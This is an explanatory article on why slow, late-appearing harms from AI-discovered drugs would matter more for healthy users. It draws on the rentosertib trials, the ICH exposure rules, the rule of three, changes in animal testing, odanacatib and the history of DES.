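# Slow-emerging harms from AI-discovered treatments in healthy people

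## What is an AI-discovered treatment, and which ones might healthy people take?

An AI-discovered treatment is a drug, vaccine or other biomedical product whose biological target, active ingredient or both came largely from artificial intelligence. Developers have so far aimed most of them at serious diseases, where patients with few other options may reasonably accept considerable risk. Healthy people might take such a product to prevent illness, slow ageing or manage a normal stage of life such as menopause, but they have less to gain from it and so less reason to accept risk. If it injures them, the injury may appear only years or decades after the first dose, or in their children. Doctors and regulators struggled with such slow harms long before anyone used AI to look for drugs.

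### Rentosertib and the ageing clocks

Insilico Medicine, a biotechnology company centered on generative AI, first developed rentosertib for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis (IPF), a disease that scars the lungs and has no known cause. Patients live three to four years on average after diagnosis, according to *New Hope for Idiopathic Pulmonary Fibrosis* (2025), a summary from Peking Union Medical College Hospital (PUMCH), whose doctors led the drug's main trial. The long-established drugs, nintedanib and pirfenidone, slow the loss of lung function but do not restore it.

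That trial was a phase 2a study, a small early test in patients that mainly checks safety and dose. Springer Nature Communities' *AI Meets IPF*, the developers' own account, reports that 71 patients at about twenty Chinese hospitals took part for 12 weeks. Eighteen took 30 mg once a day, 18 took 30 mg twice a day, 18 took 60 mg once a day and 17 took a placebo, and neither the patients nor their doctors knew who was in which group. The usual measure in IPF is forced vital capacity, the volume of air a person can blow out after a full breath. On average, it rose by 98.4 ml on the highest dose (95% confidence interval 10.9 to 185.9) and fell by 20.3 ml on placebo (interval −116.1 to 75.6). The intervals are wide, as expected with such small groups, and they overlap.

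Buntz (2025) reported in *Insilico's AI-designed rentosertib shows promise in first phase 2a trial results* that seven patients stopped treatment because of "liver injury or dysfunction", four of them while also taking nintedanib. Only 12 of the 18 people on the highest dose (67%) finished the course, compared with 88% of those on placebo. PUMCH reports that 14.8% of patients had liver abnormalities, the same share had diarrhoea, and all side effects cleared up once patients stopped the drug. These risks are tolerable in a treatment for such a lethal disease.

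In September 2026 Insilico's researchers published a second analysis of the same trial, this time of ageing. Forty-two of the patients had given blood at the start and at weeks 2, 4 and 12, and the researchers analysed the samples with six proteomic ageing clocks. *Proteomic aging clocks in epidemiological studies* (Xiao, Lau and colleagues, 2026) describes these clocks as models that estimate biological age from large numbers of protein measurements. Researchers build a clock by taking blood from many people whose age or date of death is known, then fitting a model that predicts age or death from the proteins. A 67-year-old man whose blood proteins resemble those of a typical 63-year-old gets a reading of 63.

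The Next Web's *Insilico says its AI-designed lung drug lowered biological age markers* reports that the analysis covered 2,841 proteins and used 55,319 profiles from UK Biobank, a large British health study, as the reference. All six clocks gave younger readings for the treated groups. The largest shift was at week 4 in patients taking 30 mg twice a day, who measured 2.7 to 3.5 years younger than expected on the clocks built to predict calendar age. In its own summary, Insilico gave figures of three to four years, and up to six on certain clocks.

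The shift is probably not due to chance. Six clocks, three doses and three follow-up dates make 54 comparisons, and 21 passed the researchers' threshold for statistical significance. In the peer review file of *Integration of proteomic aging clocks in a phase 2a clinical trial*, Insilico's founder, Alex Zhavoronkov, reports that randomly shuffling patients between groups produced 0.15 such results on average. The agreement among the six clocks is slightly weaker evidence than it seems, though, because, as one of the journal's reviewers pointed out, they share many input proteins.

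The meaning of the shift is much less clear. Researchers build ageing clocks from proteins that differ between young and old people, and many of the same proteins differ between sick and well people of the same age. A drug that reduces lung inflammation should therefore make a patient's blood look younger even if it has no effect on ageing. The same reviewer called this the central problem with the study. The study's researchers replied that gains in lung capacity correlated only weakly with gains on the clocks, and that on 30 mg twice a day the protein changes were the opposite of those normally seen with age in UK Biobank. But lung capacity is only a partial measure of how ill someone is, so a weak correlation with it proves little. The researchers eventually conceded that the clocks alone cannot separate an effect on ageing from an effect on the scarred lung, and that confirmation would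 require studying people without the disease, according to Medical Economics' *AI-designed drug could slow aging* (2026).

The makeup of the sample also matters when applying the results to healthy people. It included only patients who had completed the trial, nine to eleven in each group, so it excluded those who dropped out, presumably including those with liver injury. Six of the 42 patients in the sample had severe side effects, two of them on placebo, and the results held when these six were excluded. That is some reassurance, but it doesn't make up for the missing data from patients who dropped out.

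The effect peaked at week 4 and had weakened on many of the clocks by week 12, so a reviewer asked whether continued medication might be doing some harm. Zhavoronkov thought the limits of the clocks were a more likely explanation, since most of the protein changes persisted, but twelve weeks of data are not enough to show which explanation is right. He also said he had revised the paper to acknowledge possible adverse effects from continued treatment.

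A clock reading is a surrogate endpoint, a quick measurement used in place of the outcome people care about, as a cholesterol test is used in place of counting heart attacks. These readings predict mortality across large populations, but that does not show that a drug which lowers the reading lengthens anyone's life. According to The Next Web, no regulator licenses a drug on a change in proteomic age. The cardiologist Eric Topol, who had no part in the work, found the drug encouraging but noted that nobody has run a definitive trial.

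### Where AI comes into discovery

Drug discovery usually starts with a target, most often a protein whose activity a drug could change to affect a disease. Insilico's target-finding software, PandaOmics, ranked candidates using genetic and metabolic data from patients with lung fibrosis, along with scientific papers and trial results. *The Millennia-Long Development of Drugs Associated with the 80-Year-Old Artificial Intelligence Story*, a review of AI in drug research, says the developers trained the model to predict targets using only data from before a fixed date. They then filtered the list for proteins that a small molecule could reach and that were new enough to patent. TNIK ranked first. Cancer researchers had studied this enzyme for years, but no one had tested a drug against it in a fibrosis trial.

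The next step is to find a molecule that acts on the target. Insilico used generative software, which proposes new compounds, whereas older programs mostly sorted through existing ones. According to *A Scoping Review of Emerging Treatments in the Pipeline*, the compounds had to form a hydrogen bond at a specific point in the enzyme's hinge region and have a water-repelling part that would fill the deep pocket of the binding site. Ren and colleagues (2024) report in *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models* that getting from target discovery to a preclinical candidate took roughly 18 months. The industry average from the start of a project to a candidate is two and a half to four years, according to Springer Nature Communities.

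Software can also predict how well the gut will absorb a candidate drug, how quickly the liver will break it down, and whether it is likely to be toxic. Chemists use these predictions to discard weak compounds before spending money on making them. They still have to test the rest in cells, animals and people.

Insilico used ageing clocks in its search for drug targets, and TNIK, the target of rentosertib, scored well partly because it features in several of them. It is therefore not very surprising that rentosertib changes the readings of such clocks. Zhavoronkov conceded a version of this point to the reviewers and removed one analysis from the ageing paper because of it.

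Rentosertib clearly deserves the label "AI-discovered", but zasocitinib, a once-daily pill for plaque psoriasis, is a harder case. AI played no part in identifying its target, an immune-signalling enzyme called TYK2. Human genetics had pointed to the enzyme, and Bristol Myers Squibb has sold a TYK2 drug, Sotyktu, since 2022. The molecule came from Nimbus Therapeutics and the software company Schrödinger, and the Japanese company Takeda later bought it. Schrödinger's method simulates the physics of how a compound binds to a protein and uses machine learning to extend those calculations to far more compounds than anyone could simulate one by one.

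People who call zasocitinib AI-discovered stress that computers did most of the choosing. Those who object say that physical simulation is much older than modern AI, and that machine learning only made it faster. Both descriptions are accurate, and the disagreement is over the word "largely" in the definition. The objectors have the better case on the drug's target. On the molecule, it seems fair to treat zasocitinib as a borderline case.

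Whether zasocitinib counts as AI-discovered will affect a good deal of publicity, because the drug is far ahead of its rivals. Pharmaphorum's *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1* (2026), which never mentions AI, reports that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has begun a priority review and should decide in mid-March 2027. In a head-to-head trial, 35% of patients on zasocitinib had completely clear skin at week 16, against 14% on Sotyktu. If the FDA approves zasocitinib, some headlines will call it the first AI-discovered drug and others will dispute that. Neither description will help a patient much in judging its safety in 2045, and whether an AI origin changes the risk of slow harm is a separate question.

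### What is approved and what is in trials

A new drug normally goes through three phases of trials before a regulator decides on approval, which is permission to sell it for a stated use. In phase 1, a few dozen people, often healthy ones, take the drug so researchers can see how the body handles it. Ren and colleagues reported such a trial of rentosertib in 78 healthy participants. Phase 2 looks for a workable dose and early signs of benefit in patients, as in the rentosertib trial of 71 patients. Phase 3 compares the drug with a placebo or an existing treatment in a larger group. Rentosertib's phase 3 trial involves about 320 patients over 52 weeks, according to PharmaShots, and Insilico Medicine (2026) announced the first dose on 9 September. Pharmacovigilance is the detection and assessment of a medicine's harms, mainly once it is on the market. For example, doctors' reports linking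 a pill to an unusual number of liver failures would be a safety signal, which justifies an investigation but doesn't prove that the pill caused the failures.

As of early December 2026, no regulator has approved a drug that clearly meets the definition of AI-discovered. Some approvals are borderline. In early 2020, the company BenevolentAI used its software to identify baricitinib, an arthritis drug already on sale, as a treatment for Covid-19. The FDA later approved that use, but AI had not discovered the drug or its target. In 2022, South Korea approved the Covid vaccine SKYCovione, whose protein particle researchers at the University of Washington had designed by computer, mostly with methods that predate the current kind of AI. If the definition is broad enough to include SKYCovione, healthy people have been using AI-discovered treatments for four years.

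The rest of the pipeline is small, and its record is mixed. Bilodeau (2026) wrote in *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?* that few AI drugs have reached clinical trials, and that although they have done better than conventional drugs in phase 1, the advantage may not last. Buntz cites earlier analyses in which about 40% of AI-originated compounds got through phase 2, roughly the ordinary rate. Several well-known candidates have failed, including Verge Genomics's drug for the nerve disease ALS, a cancer drug from Exscientia and a dermatitis drug from BenevolentAI. Insilico alone had ten candidates in human trials by June 2025. These trial results help show whether the drugs work and whether they cause harm within months, but not what happens to a user after twenty years.

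### How healthy people would come to take them

Vaccines are the most direct way for AI-discovered treatments to reach healthy people, because healthy people are their normal users. One such vaccine, pEVAC-PS, is already in trials. It is a needle-free DNA vaccine from the University of Cambridge and its spin-out company DIOSynVax. Its developers used the genetic sequences of many related coronaviruses to compute an antigen, the part of a vaccine that the immune system learns to recognise. They hope it will protect against future coronaviruses as well as the ones behind SARS and Covid-19. Results from a phase 1 trial in 39 healthy volunteers were reported in June 2026. Like zasocitinib, pEVAC-PS is a borderline case of an AI-discovered treatment, because its design relies heavily on reconstructing the viruses' family tree. It does show that a computer-designed product can be intended for healthy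 people from the start.

Many healthy people already take drugs to prevent heart disease or lose weight. Millions who feel well take statins because a blood test showed high cholesterol. Weight-loss drugs treat obesity, which is a disease, but they also attract people who are only a little heavier than they would like to be. A company that can find molecules faster has a strong commercial reason to work on conditions like these, because they offer many customers who may stay on treatment for decades. These conditions also have well-established surrogate endpoints, so a trial can show a benefit quickly.

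Ageing would be the largest market, and it would include many healthy people. "If you manage to add 3 years to everyone's life", Zhavoronkov told The Next Web, the gain in productivity and savings would run to trillions of dollars. In their Springer Nature Communities account, the developers call TNIK an "ideal target to pursue indication expansion" (approval for further uses) once trials have established that blocking it is safe.

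Trials of older drugs show what an early ageing study can look like. In one called REPROGRAM, listed on the public clinical trial register ISRCTN, healthy older volunteers take metformin, fisetin or spermidine, none of which came from AI, for three weeks. The trial has no placebo group and mainly tests whether the number of worn-out "senescent" cells in a sample of body fat goes down. This is a sensible first look at the biology, but it would be a poor basis for selling people a pill to take for thirty years.

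Healthy people may also take a drug before any trial has tested it against ageing. In the United States, once the FDA has approved a drug for one use, doctors may legally prescribe it for another. If rentosertib wins approval for IPF, a clinic could offer it to a healthy 50-year-old the same month, based on results from six ageing clocks in 42 patients with lung disease.

### Why the same side effect weighs more in a healthy person

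Suppose a drug cuts a person's chance of dying over the next three years by a fifth, but has a side effect that kills one user in 200. For a patient whose chance of dying in that time is 50%, the drug lowers it to 40%, and the side effect adds back half a percentage point. Almost anyone would accept that. A healthy person might start with a 1% chance of dying. The drug lowers it by only 0.2 points, to 0.8%, while the side effect still adds half a point, so this person is more likely to die with the drug than without it.

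If *p* is a person's risk without treatment, *r* is the fraction of that risk the drug removes, and *h* is the chance that the drug causes an equally serious injury, the drug is worth taking only if *p* × *r* is greater than *h*. In healthy people, *p* is lower than in sick people, often by a factor of fifty or more, while *h* is about the same.

Rentosertib's liver injuries occurred in seven of 71 patients, or about 10%. Leaving out the four who were also on nintedanib, the rate is about 4%, which would be about 40,000 people among a million healthy users. This is a rough illustration, not a forecast, since the patients were few, ill and mostly elderly, and the injuries cleared up when treatment stopped. But a rate of liver injury that a lung specialist can manage with regular blood tests would be a public health problem in a longevity pill.

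The difference between sick and healthy users is even larger for a slow harm than for a liver injury that appears within 12 weeks. Suppose rentosertib caused a cancer that took 15 years to develop (there is no evidence that it does). Few patients with IPF would live long enough to get it, so the risk would hardly count against the drug for them, and even a very large trial in these patients could not reveal it. A healthy person who started taking the drug at 45 could develop the cancer at 60.

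### The measurements behind a claim of harm

That 15-year gap is the latency, the time between exposure to a treatment and when the harm it causes appears. A few other measures often come up in arguments about slow harm, and one invented example can illustrate most of them.

Suppose that 20 in every 10,000 women of a certain age develop a disease each year without taking any drug. This is the background rate. Among women who take a new pill, the rate is 25 in 10,000. The hazard ratio is the rate of an event in the treated group divided by the rate in the comparison group, here 25 divided by 20, or 1.25. A newspaper might report this as a 25% increase in risk. The absolute risk, which is the number of events in a given number of people over a given time, rises by five cases per 10,000 women a year. If two million women take the pill, that is 1,000 extra cases a year.

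A hazard ratio alone is a poor guide to how many people a drug will hurt, because that also depends on how common the disease is without the drug. If the background rate were one in a million a year, a drug that multiplied it by ten would cause nine extra cases a year among a million users. The background rate also affects how easily doctors notice the harm. Nine extra cases of a disease they almost never see may well make someone suspicious. But a thousand extra cases of a common disease can go unnoticed among the thousands that would have occurred anyway, and no doctor can tell by looking at a patient whether the drug caused her disease.

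Researchers count follow-up in person-years, where one person-year is one person followed for one year. A study can accumulate many person-years without following anyone for long. A trial that follows 5,000 people for one year and a trial that follows 500 people for ten years both yield 5,000 person-years, but only the second could detect a harm that takes six years to appear.

Once a product is on sale, most of the evidence comes from comparing people who chose to take it with people who did not. These comparisons can be confounded, meaning that some other difference between the two groups produces an apparent effect of the treatment or hides a real one. People who buy a pill to slow ageing will probably smoke less, exercise more and see a doctor more often than people who don't. Even if the pill slowly damaged their hearts, they might still have fewer heart attacks than everyone else.

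## Why do tests before approval miss harms that appear late?

Regulators require randomised trials before they approve almost any new medicine. These trials largely avoid confounding, because chance decides who gets the drug and who gets the placebo, but they miss slow harms, mainly because they are too small and too short. When a regulator approves a pill that people may take for thirty years, often only a few thousand people have tried it, and hardly any of them for more than a year or two.

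### How many people try a drug before approval

The usual minimum for testing before approval comes from *Population Exposure* (1995), a guideline from the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH) that is better known as E1. Regulators and drug companies use ICH to agree on common testing standards. E1 covers drugs taken continuously or on and off for more than six months to treat conditions that are not life-threatening. The European Medicines Agency still lists this version as current in *ICH E1 Population exposure*.

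ICH expects about 1,500 people in total to have taken the drug, including those who took it only briefly. Between 300 and 600 of them should have taken it for six months at the dose meant for patients, and 100 for at least a year. Japan accepts a total of as few as 500, because companies there must keep monitoring a drug after launch. A company can usually apply for approval with the six-month data. It must submit the one-year data before approval in the United States and Japan, but can do so afterwards in Europe.

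These numbers rest on evidence that most side effects first occur, and are most frequent, within the first few months of treatment. ICH admitted that the evidence on timing was incomplete and the choice of 100 people was largely a matter of judgement. The evidence is also biased, because researchers who watch most patients for only a few months will mostly find side effects that appear within that time.

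ICH expected researchers to measure side effects that affect about 1% of people within three months, but not those that affect fewer than 1 in 1,000. It said that trials may need more people or longer follow-up when animal studies or the record of related drugs raise a specific worry about late harm. The same applies when the benefit is small or rests on a surrogate endpoint, when a preventive drug is given to healthy people and will help only some of them, or when a drug might add to an already common illness.

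A pill to slow ageing would fit several of these descriptions. But ICH gave no figures for how much larger or longer the studies should be, so companies and regulators have to decide this case by case. The provision for late harms also depends on someone having a reason to suspect such harms, and when a drug is the first of its kind, there are no similar drugs whose safety records could provide one.

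### What a clean result in 100 people means

Suppose 100 people take a drug for a year and none of them suffers a particular injury. The true risk could still be well above zero, and a short calculation gives an upper limit for it.

If the risk is *p*, each person has a chance of 1 − *p* of escaping the injury. If one person's injury has no bearing on another's, the chance that all *n* people escape is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The usual upper limit is the value of *p* at which a clean result would happen only 5% of the time:

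(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*. So *n* × *p* ≈ 3, and

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

Statisticians call this the rule of three. Eypasch and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, credited it to a 1983 paper by the statistician Hanley and used it to warn fellow surgeons against overconfidence. They examined published series of keyhole operations in which no patient had died or lost a limb because of a damaged blood vessel. The risk could still have been as high as 4 in 1,000 to 12 in 100, depending on the series.

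Applied to the minimum numbers in E1, the rule gives these limits:

| People who took the drug | Time on the drug | Highest risk compatible with no cases |
|---|---|---|
| 1,500 | Any, however short | 1 in 500 |
| 600 | Six months | 1 in 200 |
| 300 | Six months | 1 in 100 |
| 100 | One year | 3 in 100 |
| None required | Ten years | No limit |

ICH used the 3% figure for the 100 people treated for a year. That may be good enough for seriously ill people, but among a million healthy users, a 3% risk would mean 30,000 injuries in the first year. A smaller risk is even easier to miss. If the drug injured 1 in 100 users within a year, about 37% of studies of this size and length would record no cases.

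The last row matters most for slow harm. Nobody in the trial took the drug for ten years, so *n* is zero and the trial puts no limit on the risk in year ten. A clean first year could count as evidence about the tenth if we assumed that the risk is the same every year. That assumption is reasonable or even pessimistic for many quick side effects, but it is wrong for a cancer that takes eight years to develop, because no cases will appear in the first seven years however dangerous the drug is.

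### Rare, late, hidden or in the wrong people

The simplest reason tests miss a harm is that it is rare, and money can largely fix this by paying for larger trials. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one case of an injury that affects 1 in 10,000 users, researchers need about 30,000 people on the product. Some Covid vaccine trials enrolled at least that many people, counting those on placebo.

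A trial can detect a late harm only by following people for longer, not by enrolling more of them. A trial long enough to catch a harm with a 15-year latency would use up most of a drug's 20-year patent. No company will volunteer to run one, and few patients would want regulators to require one for every drug.

A harm can also hide in a common disease. Take the invented pill described earlier, which raises the yearly rate of a disease from 20 to 25 cases per 10,000 women. If 750 women take it for a year and 750 take a placebo, the expected numbers are about 1.9 cases and 1.5. Nobody could tell these apart. A standard formula gives the number of cases a trial needs for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of this size, with two equal groups and the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance:

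4 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ (ln 1.25)² ≈ 630 cases

The 1.96 comes from the 5% threshold, the 0.84 from the 80% chance, and the 1.25 is the hazard ratio. At these rates, accumulating 630 cases takes about 280,000 person-years, for example by following 28,000 women for ten years. A harm of this size would injure an extra 1,000 women a year among two million users.

Finally, the harm may fall on people outside the trial. Researchers usually keep pregnant women out of early trials, and a count of participants' side effects leaves out harm to children they have later. DES, a synthetic oestrogen that doctors once prescribed in pregnancy, caused cancer in some of the daughters of women who took it, and even a complete record of the mothers' health would have missed those cases. Harm may also fall on healthy people who take a drug that companies have tested only in sick people, as in the rentosertib example.

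### How much harm a drug has caused before anyone notices

If trials miss a slow harm, the number of people it injures depends on how many start taking the drug before somebody works out what is happening. Let *U* be the number of new users each year, *L* the latency in years, *D* the further time it takes to detect the harm once the first cases appear, and *r* the risk per user. The first users start in year zero, the first injuries appear in year *L*, and doctors or regulators identify the cause in year *L* + *D*. By then *U* × (*L* + *D*) people have started the drug, and a fraction *r* of them either have the injury or will get it:

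harm already caused = *U* × (*L* + *D*) × *r*

Suppose a drug gains 2 million new users a year and harms 1 in 1,000 of them after 8 years, and the harm then takes 2 years to detect. The people who start the drug in those 10 years would have 2,000,000 × 10 × 0.001 = 20,000 cases. At the same risk, a trial programme of the minimum size in E1, with 1,500 people on the drug, would probably produce one or two cases, and they would appear about seven years after the one-year follow-up had ended.

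On the day of the warning, most of the 20,000 cases have not yet appeared. Only people who started the drug in the first two years have had its effects for eight years, and they account for about 4,000 cases. The other 16,000 will occur in people who feel well and cannot undo the exposure by stopping. Better detection alone helps little, because 16,000 cases would still have occurred even if regulators had recognised the problem when the first case appeared.

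The formula's accuracy depends on four assumptions, none of which holds for real drugs: uptake is steady, every case takes the same time to appear, each person's risk is fixed from the start of treatment, and nobody starts the drug after the warning.

If uptake instead climbs evenly from zero to 2 million new users a year over the ten years, 10 million people have started by the end and the total falls to 10,000 cases. Only 400 of those cases would have appeared by year ten, compared with 4,000 under steady uptake. With so few cases, detection would probably take longer than two years, and people would be starting treatment faster than ever.

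Latency also varies from person to person. If it averages eight years but some cases appear after four, doctors may get an early warning, and the formula will overstate the harm. The formula will also overstate the harm if the injury requires long use. For example, if only people who have taken the drug for at least five years are at risk, everyone who started more recently can avoid the injury by stopping, which halves the total in the steady-uptake example to 10,000. Even with these adjustments, harm builds up with every year of latency, in proportion to the number of people starting the drug.

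### What animal studies can and cannot show

Animal studies partly solve the problem of time, because the animals age faster than people. A rat lives for two to three years, so a two-year study covers most of its life. Such a study comes closer than any other standard test before approval to showing what lifelong use of a drug does to a mammal.

Companies used to test for cancer with long studies in two rodent species, usually rats and mice. Since 1997, according to the ICH guideline on cancer testing (last revised in 2022), the basic scheme has been one long rodent study, normally in rats, plus a second study that may be shorter. The shorter study often uses mice genetically altered to develop tumours quickly, and takes about six months. If tumours appear, researchers can investigate how the drug caused them, for example by measuring hormone levels or checking for DNA damage.

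Many positive results in rodent cancer tests are false alarms. Since the early 1970s, researchers have found many ways of causing tumours in rodents that have little or no bearing on human risk. Mouse livers are especially prone to such tumours. Results can also depend heavily on the species, and about twice as many drugs cause tumours only in rats as only in mice. ICH accepts that no single type of experiment can predict every drug's potential to cause cancer in people.

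A study that finds no tumours doesn't rule out a risk either. A typical dose group has about 50 animals of each sex, and by the rule of three, if none of 50 rats develops a tumour, the risk could still be 6%. Laboratories partly make up for small groups by giving high doses, but those doses can cause tumours through tissue damage that an ordinary dose would never produce.

ICH (2020) expects reproductive studies together to span one complete life cycle, from conception in one generation to conception in the next. There are usually three types. In the first, researchers dose animals around mating and examine fertility and the earliest stage of the embryo. In the second, normally done in two species, they look for deaths and malformations while the organs are forming. In the third, they give mothers the drug during pregnancy and nursing, and follow the offspring through weaning and puberty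 until they can breed.

Tests that dose pregnant animals and follow their offspring can reveal some delayed effects, such as infertility in the offspring. But observation normally ends around the time the offspring can reproduce, so these tests would miss a tumour that appears in middle age. Cancer studies continue into old age, but dosing usually starts after weaning, so they don't cover exposure in the womb. Neither test is designed to detect a harm that begins before birth and appears late in life.

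Companies can also omit some reproductive studies when the intended users cannot become pregnant. ICH gives the example of a drug exclusively for women past menopause. The omission is sensible for those women, but if younger women start taking the drug to delay menopause or slow ageing, some of its reproductive risks will not have been tested.

### The move away from animal tests

In April 2025 the FDA published its *Roadmap to Reducing Animal Testing in Preclinical Safety Studies*. The agency wants companies to rely more on human cells, computer models and "organs-on-chips", which are small devices in which living human cells imitate part of an organ. The Scientist's *Is This the End of Animal Testing?* reported that the FDA aims to make animal studies the exception within three to five years.

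The change began with monoclonal antibodies, a large class of drugs made from engineered immune proteins. In draft guidance from December 2025, the FDA stopped expecting six-month monkey studies for many of these drugs if the company has a three-month study and a "weight of evidence" assessment, which is a reasoned judgement based on everything already known about the drug. FDA's *Reducing Animal Testing in Nonclinical Studies* (2026), a report on the programme's first year, notes that such assessments can also replace whole sets of cancer studies that would have used more than 1,000 animals per product. ICH had already allowed them to replace the two-year rat study in 2022.

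On 21 September 2026 the FDA (2026) issued a rule replacing terms such as "animal tests" in its regulations with "nonclinical tests". The rule does not lower the standard of evidence or ban animal studies, which companies may still have to run when no other method can answer the question.

Supporters of the change have a strong case on quick harms. The FDA's main example is TGN1412, an antibody that caused no ill effects in monkeys at up to 500 times the planned human dose. In 2006, six healthy volunteers took it, and within minutes all six began having a violent immune reaction that led to multiple organ failure. The antibody's target works differently in monkeys and people, and researchers later developed tests with human blood cells to detect this kind of danger. The FDA also notes that over 90% of drugs that look safe in animals are never approved. This figure is weaker evidence than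 it sounds, since it includes drugs that failed because they did not work.

However, TGN1412 injured people within minutes, and a test on human cells can easily run that long. It is much harder to see how cells on a chip could reproduce fifteen years of exposure in a body with changing hormones and an ageing immune system. The FDA says in the same report that validated alternatives exist for some harms, such as allergic skin reactions, but not yet for chronic toxicity or harm to development. Computer models might eventually help, but they too need to be trained on records of slow harms.

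The amount of safety information lost depends on which study the change affects. Six months is a small part of a monkey's life, so shortening that study to three months probably loses little information about harms that take decades to appear. Losing the two-year rat study matters more because, although it gives many false alarms, it covers most of a rat's life. A weight-of-evidence assessment can do as well or better if scientists have studied the drug's target for decades, especially if people born with a faulty version of the target have lived long and healthy lives. There may be little evidence to assess if the target is unfamiliar.

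The FDA adjusts its testing requirements to the seriousness of the disease. FDA's *CDER Streamlined Nonclinical Studies and Acceptable New Approach Methodologies (NAMs)*, a table of possible reductions in animal testing, includes shorter chronic studies for drugs against diseases such as advanced cancer, and often no studies of whether those drugs cause cancer in animals. It also allows companies working on rare diseases to submit results from such cancer studies after approval in some cases. These allowances make sense for patients who may otherwise die soon, but not for healthy people who take the same drug off-label before anyone has done the missing studies.

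### Why benefit shows up before harm

Developers know what benefit they are looking for, so they can choose a surrogate endpoint in advance, check that it predicts the outcome people care about, and use it to finish a trial sooner. They cannot do the same for an unknown harm, because they do not know which organ to watch. Some familiar harms do have early markers. For example, blood tests can reveal liver damage, and a heart tracing can warn of certain dangerous rhythms. But most of these markers are for harms that appear fairly quickly, and no general blood test can predict a cancer that will start in ten years.

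Osteoporosis, which weakens the bones and often causes no symptoms until one breaks, shows how trials can provide good evidence of a drug's benefit well before late harms appear. On 19 December 2025 the FDA (2025) accepted a change in hip bone density after 24 months as a substitute for counting fractures in trials of drugs for women past menopause. Fracture trials had needed many people and taken two to five years. According to the University of Sheffield's *Breakthrough set to accelerate osteoporosis drug development*, the decision drew on data from 52 randomised trials and will make future studies smaller, faster and cheaper. Bone density is among the best surrogate measures of benefit.

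Merck's osteoporosis drug odanacatib increased bone density and prevented fractures. The company tested it against a placebo in 16,071 women aged 65 or over. Over a median of about three years, 65 women on the drug broke a hip, compared with 125 on placebo. But 136 women on the drug had a stroke, compared with 104 on placebo, a hazard ratio of 1.32 (95% confidence interval 1.02 to 1.70).

Even a trial of that size left room for doubt. The broader count of strokes, heart attacks and deaths from heart or circulatory disease was 273 on odanacatib and 245 on placebo, a difference that chance could explain. About half of the women continued into an extension of the trial. With the extra follow-up, the counts rose to 401 and 343, a difference unlikely to be due to chance, and Merck abandoned the drug.

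A smaller trial of odanacatib could have measured only bone density to show that the drug worked. If Merck had followed 1,000 women for two years, with half on placebo, the stroke rates in the real trial imply about four strokes on placebo and five or six on the drug. The benefit would have been clear, but a difference of one or two strokes would have looked like chance. Merck could detect the extra strokes in the real trial mainly because it had needed so many women to count fractures.

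A trial that used a faster surrogate, such as an ageing clock that shifts within weeks, would leave even less time for harm to appear. Under E1, regulators can ask for a larger safety study when the evidence of benefit comes from a surrogate. A company that has shown its drug's benefit in a small trial has little commercial reason to run one voluntarily.

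## How was the harm of DES found, and why did it take three decades?

Merck noticed the extra strokes among women taking odanacatib because it was still following them in a large trial. Nobody was systematically following the women who took DES, and the cancer that exposed the drug's dangers appeared in their daughters. Doctors began giving DES to pregnant women around 1940, but nobody showed the link to the daughters' cancer until 1971. About twenty of those years were latency, which no monitoring could have shortened. Doctors could still have avoided much of the harm, because by 1953 they had good evidence that the drug did not work.

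### A treatment for miscarriage

A British team led by the biochemist Charles Dodds announced DES in 1938. It was the first synthetic oestrogen, and unlike natural oestrogen it worked well as a pill. The FDA approved it in 1941 for conditions such as menopausal symptoms, and in 1947 for use in pregnancy. At the time, US law required companies to show that a drug was safe, but not that it worked.

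The case for using DES in pregnancy came mainly from Olive and George Smith, a married couple who studied pregnancy hormones in Boston. Supporters believed that a malfunctioning placenta caused many miscarriages and stillbirths, and that DES could correct the malfunction. In 1948 Olive Smith reported good results in women who had all taken the drug, so there was no way to tell how they would have fared without it. The Smiths' next study included untreated women. According to *DES clinical experiment (prevention of late pregnancy complications), 1949*, a summary on a campaign website, more of the treated mothers' full-term babies weighed over eight pounds.

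Individual cases also persuaded doctors. Testing Treatments, a guide to medical research, describes a British obstetrician whose patient had had two stillbirths. He gave her DES in her third pregnancy, and the baby lived. He wondered whether she could now manage without the drug, so he withheld it in her fourth, and the baby died in the womb. But most women who have lost one or two pregnancies later have a living child without any treatment, so doctors who gave them all DES would mostly see successes.

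Promotion then spread from women with a history of miscarriage to healthy women. In *Adverse Health Outcomes in Women Exposed In-Utero to Diethylstilbestrol*, a 2011 talk to US government cancer advisers, the epidemiologist Robert Hoover showed a 1957 advertisement from a major medical journal. It recommended a DES product "for routine prophylaxis in ALL pregnancies" and promised "bigger and stronger babies". It also cited a series of 1,200 patients in which 96% had a live birth, but gave no figure for untreated women. Most pregnancies that get past the early months end in a live birth anyway.

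### The Chicago trial

By the time that advertisement appeared, Dieckmann, Davis and colleagues had already tested the Smiths' claims at the Chicago Lying-in Hospital (*Does the Administration of Diethylstilbestrol during Pregnancy have Therapeutic Value?*, 1953). They gave 840 pregnant women DES on the Smiths' dosing schedule and 806 others an identical placebo. The women took the tablets for 15 weeks on average. DES did not reduce miscarriages, premature births, deaths around the time of birth, or toxaemia, a dangerous rise in blood pressure during pregnancy. The team then adjusted the groups to more closely resemble the Smiths' patients and still found no benefit.

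The Smiths attended the meeting where Dieckmann presented these results, and George Smith said he wished they had given their own untreated patients a placebo. He also said they had left out every woman who miscarried before the baby could have survived, so their study could not have shown whether DES prevented early miscarriage. Another doctor, Willard Allen, reported "virtually identical" results from 350 pregnancies he had studied. Hoover lists three smaller controlled trials published between 1953 and 1955, none of which found a benefit. Together with Dieckmann's, they covered more than 2,600 women.

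The Chicago data may even have contained evidence of harm. In *Dangers of diethylstilboestrol* (1978), Brackbill and Berendes reanalysed the published figures and concluded that DES had significantly increased miscarriages, premature births and deaths of newborns. Hoover gives p-values of 0.04, 0.03 and 0.01 for these results. They suggest harm, but Dieckmann's team had measured many outcomes, and the reanalysis came after the dangers of DES were well known. It is much more certain that DES had no benefit, since four trials found none.

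DES did not prevent miscarriages, so even a tiny risk was too much. It had no benefit to weigh against the later cancers, unlike odanacatib, where fewer broken hips had to be weighed against more strokes. A trial lasting a few months could disprove the quick benefit doctors believed in, and that trial had been done. The history of DES is therefore a better argument for testing benefits properly than for withholding an effective drug until decades of safety data exist.

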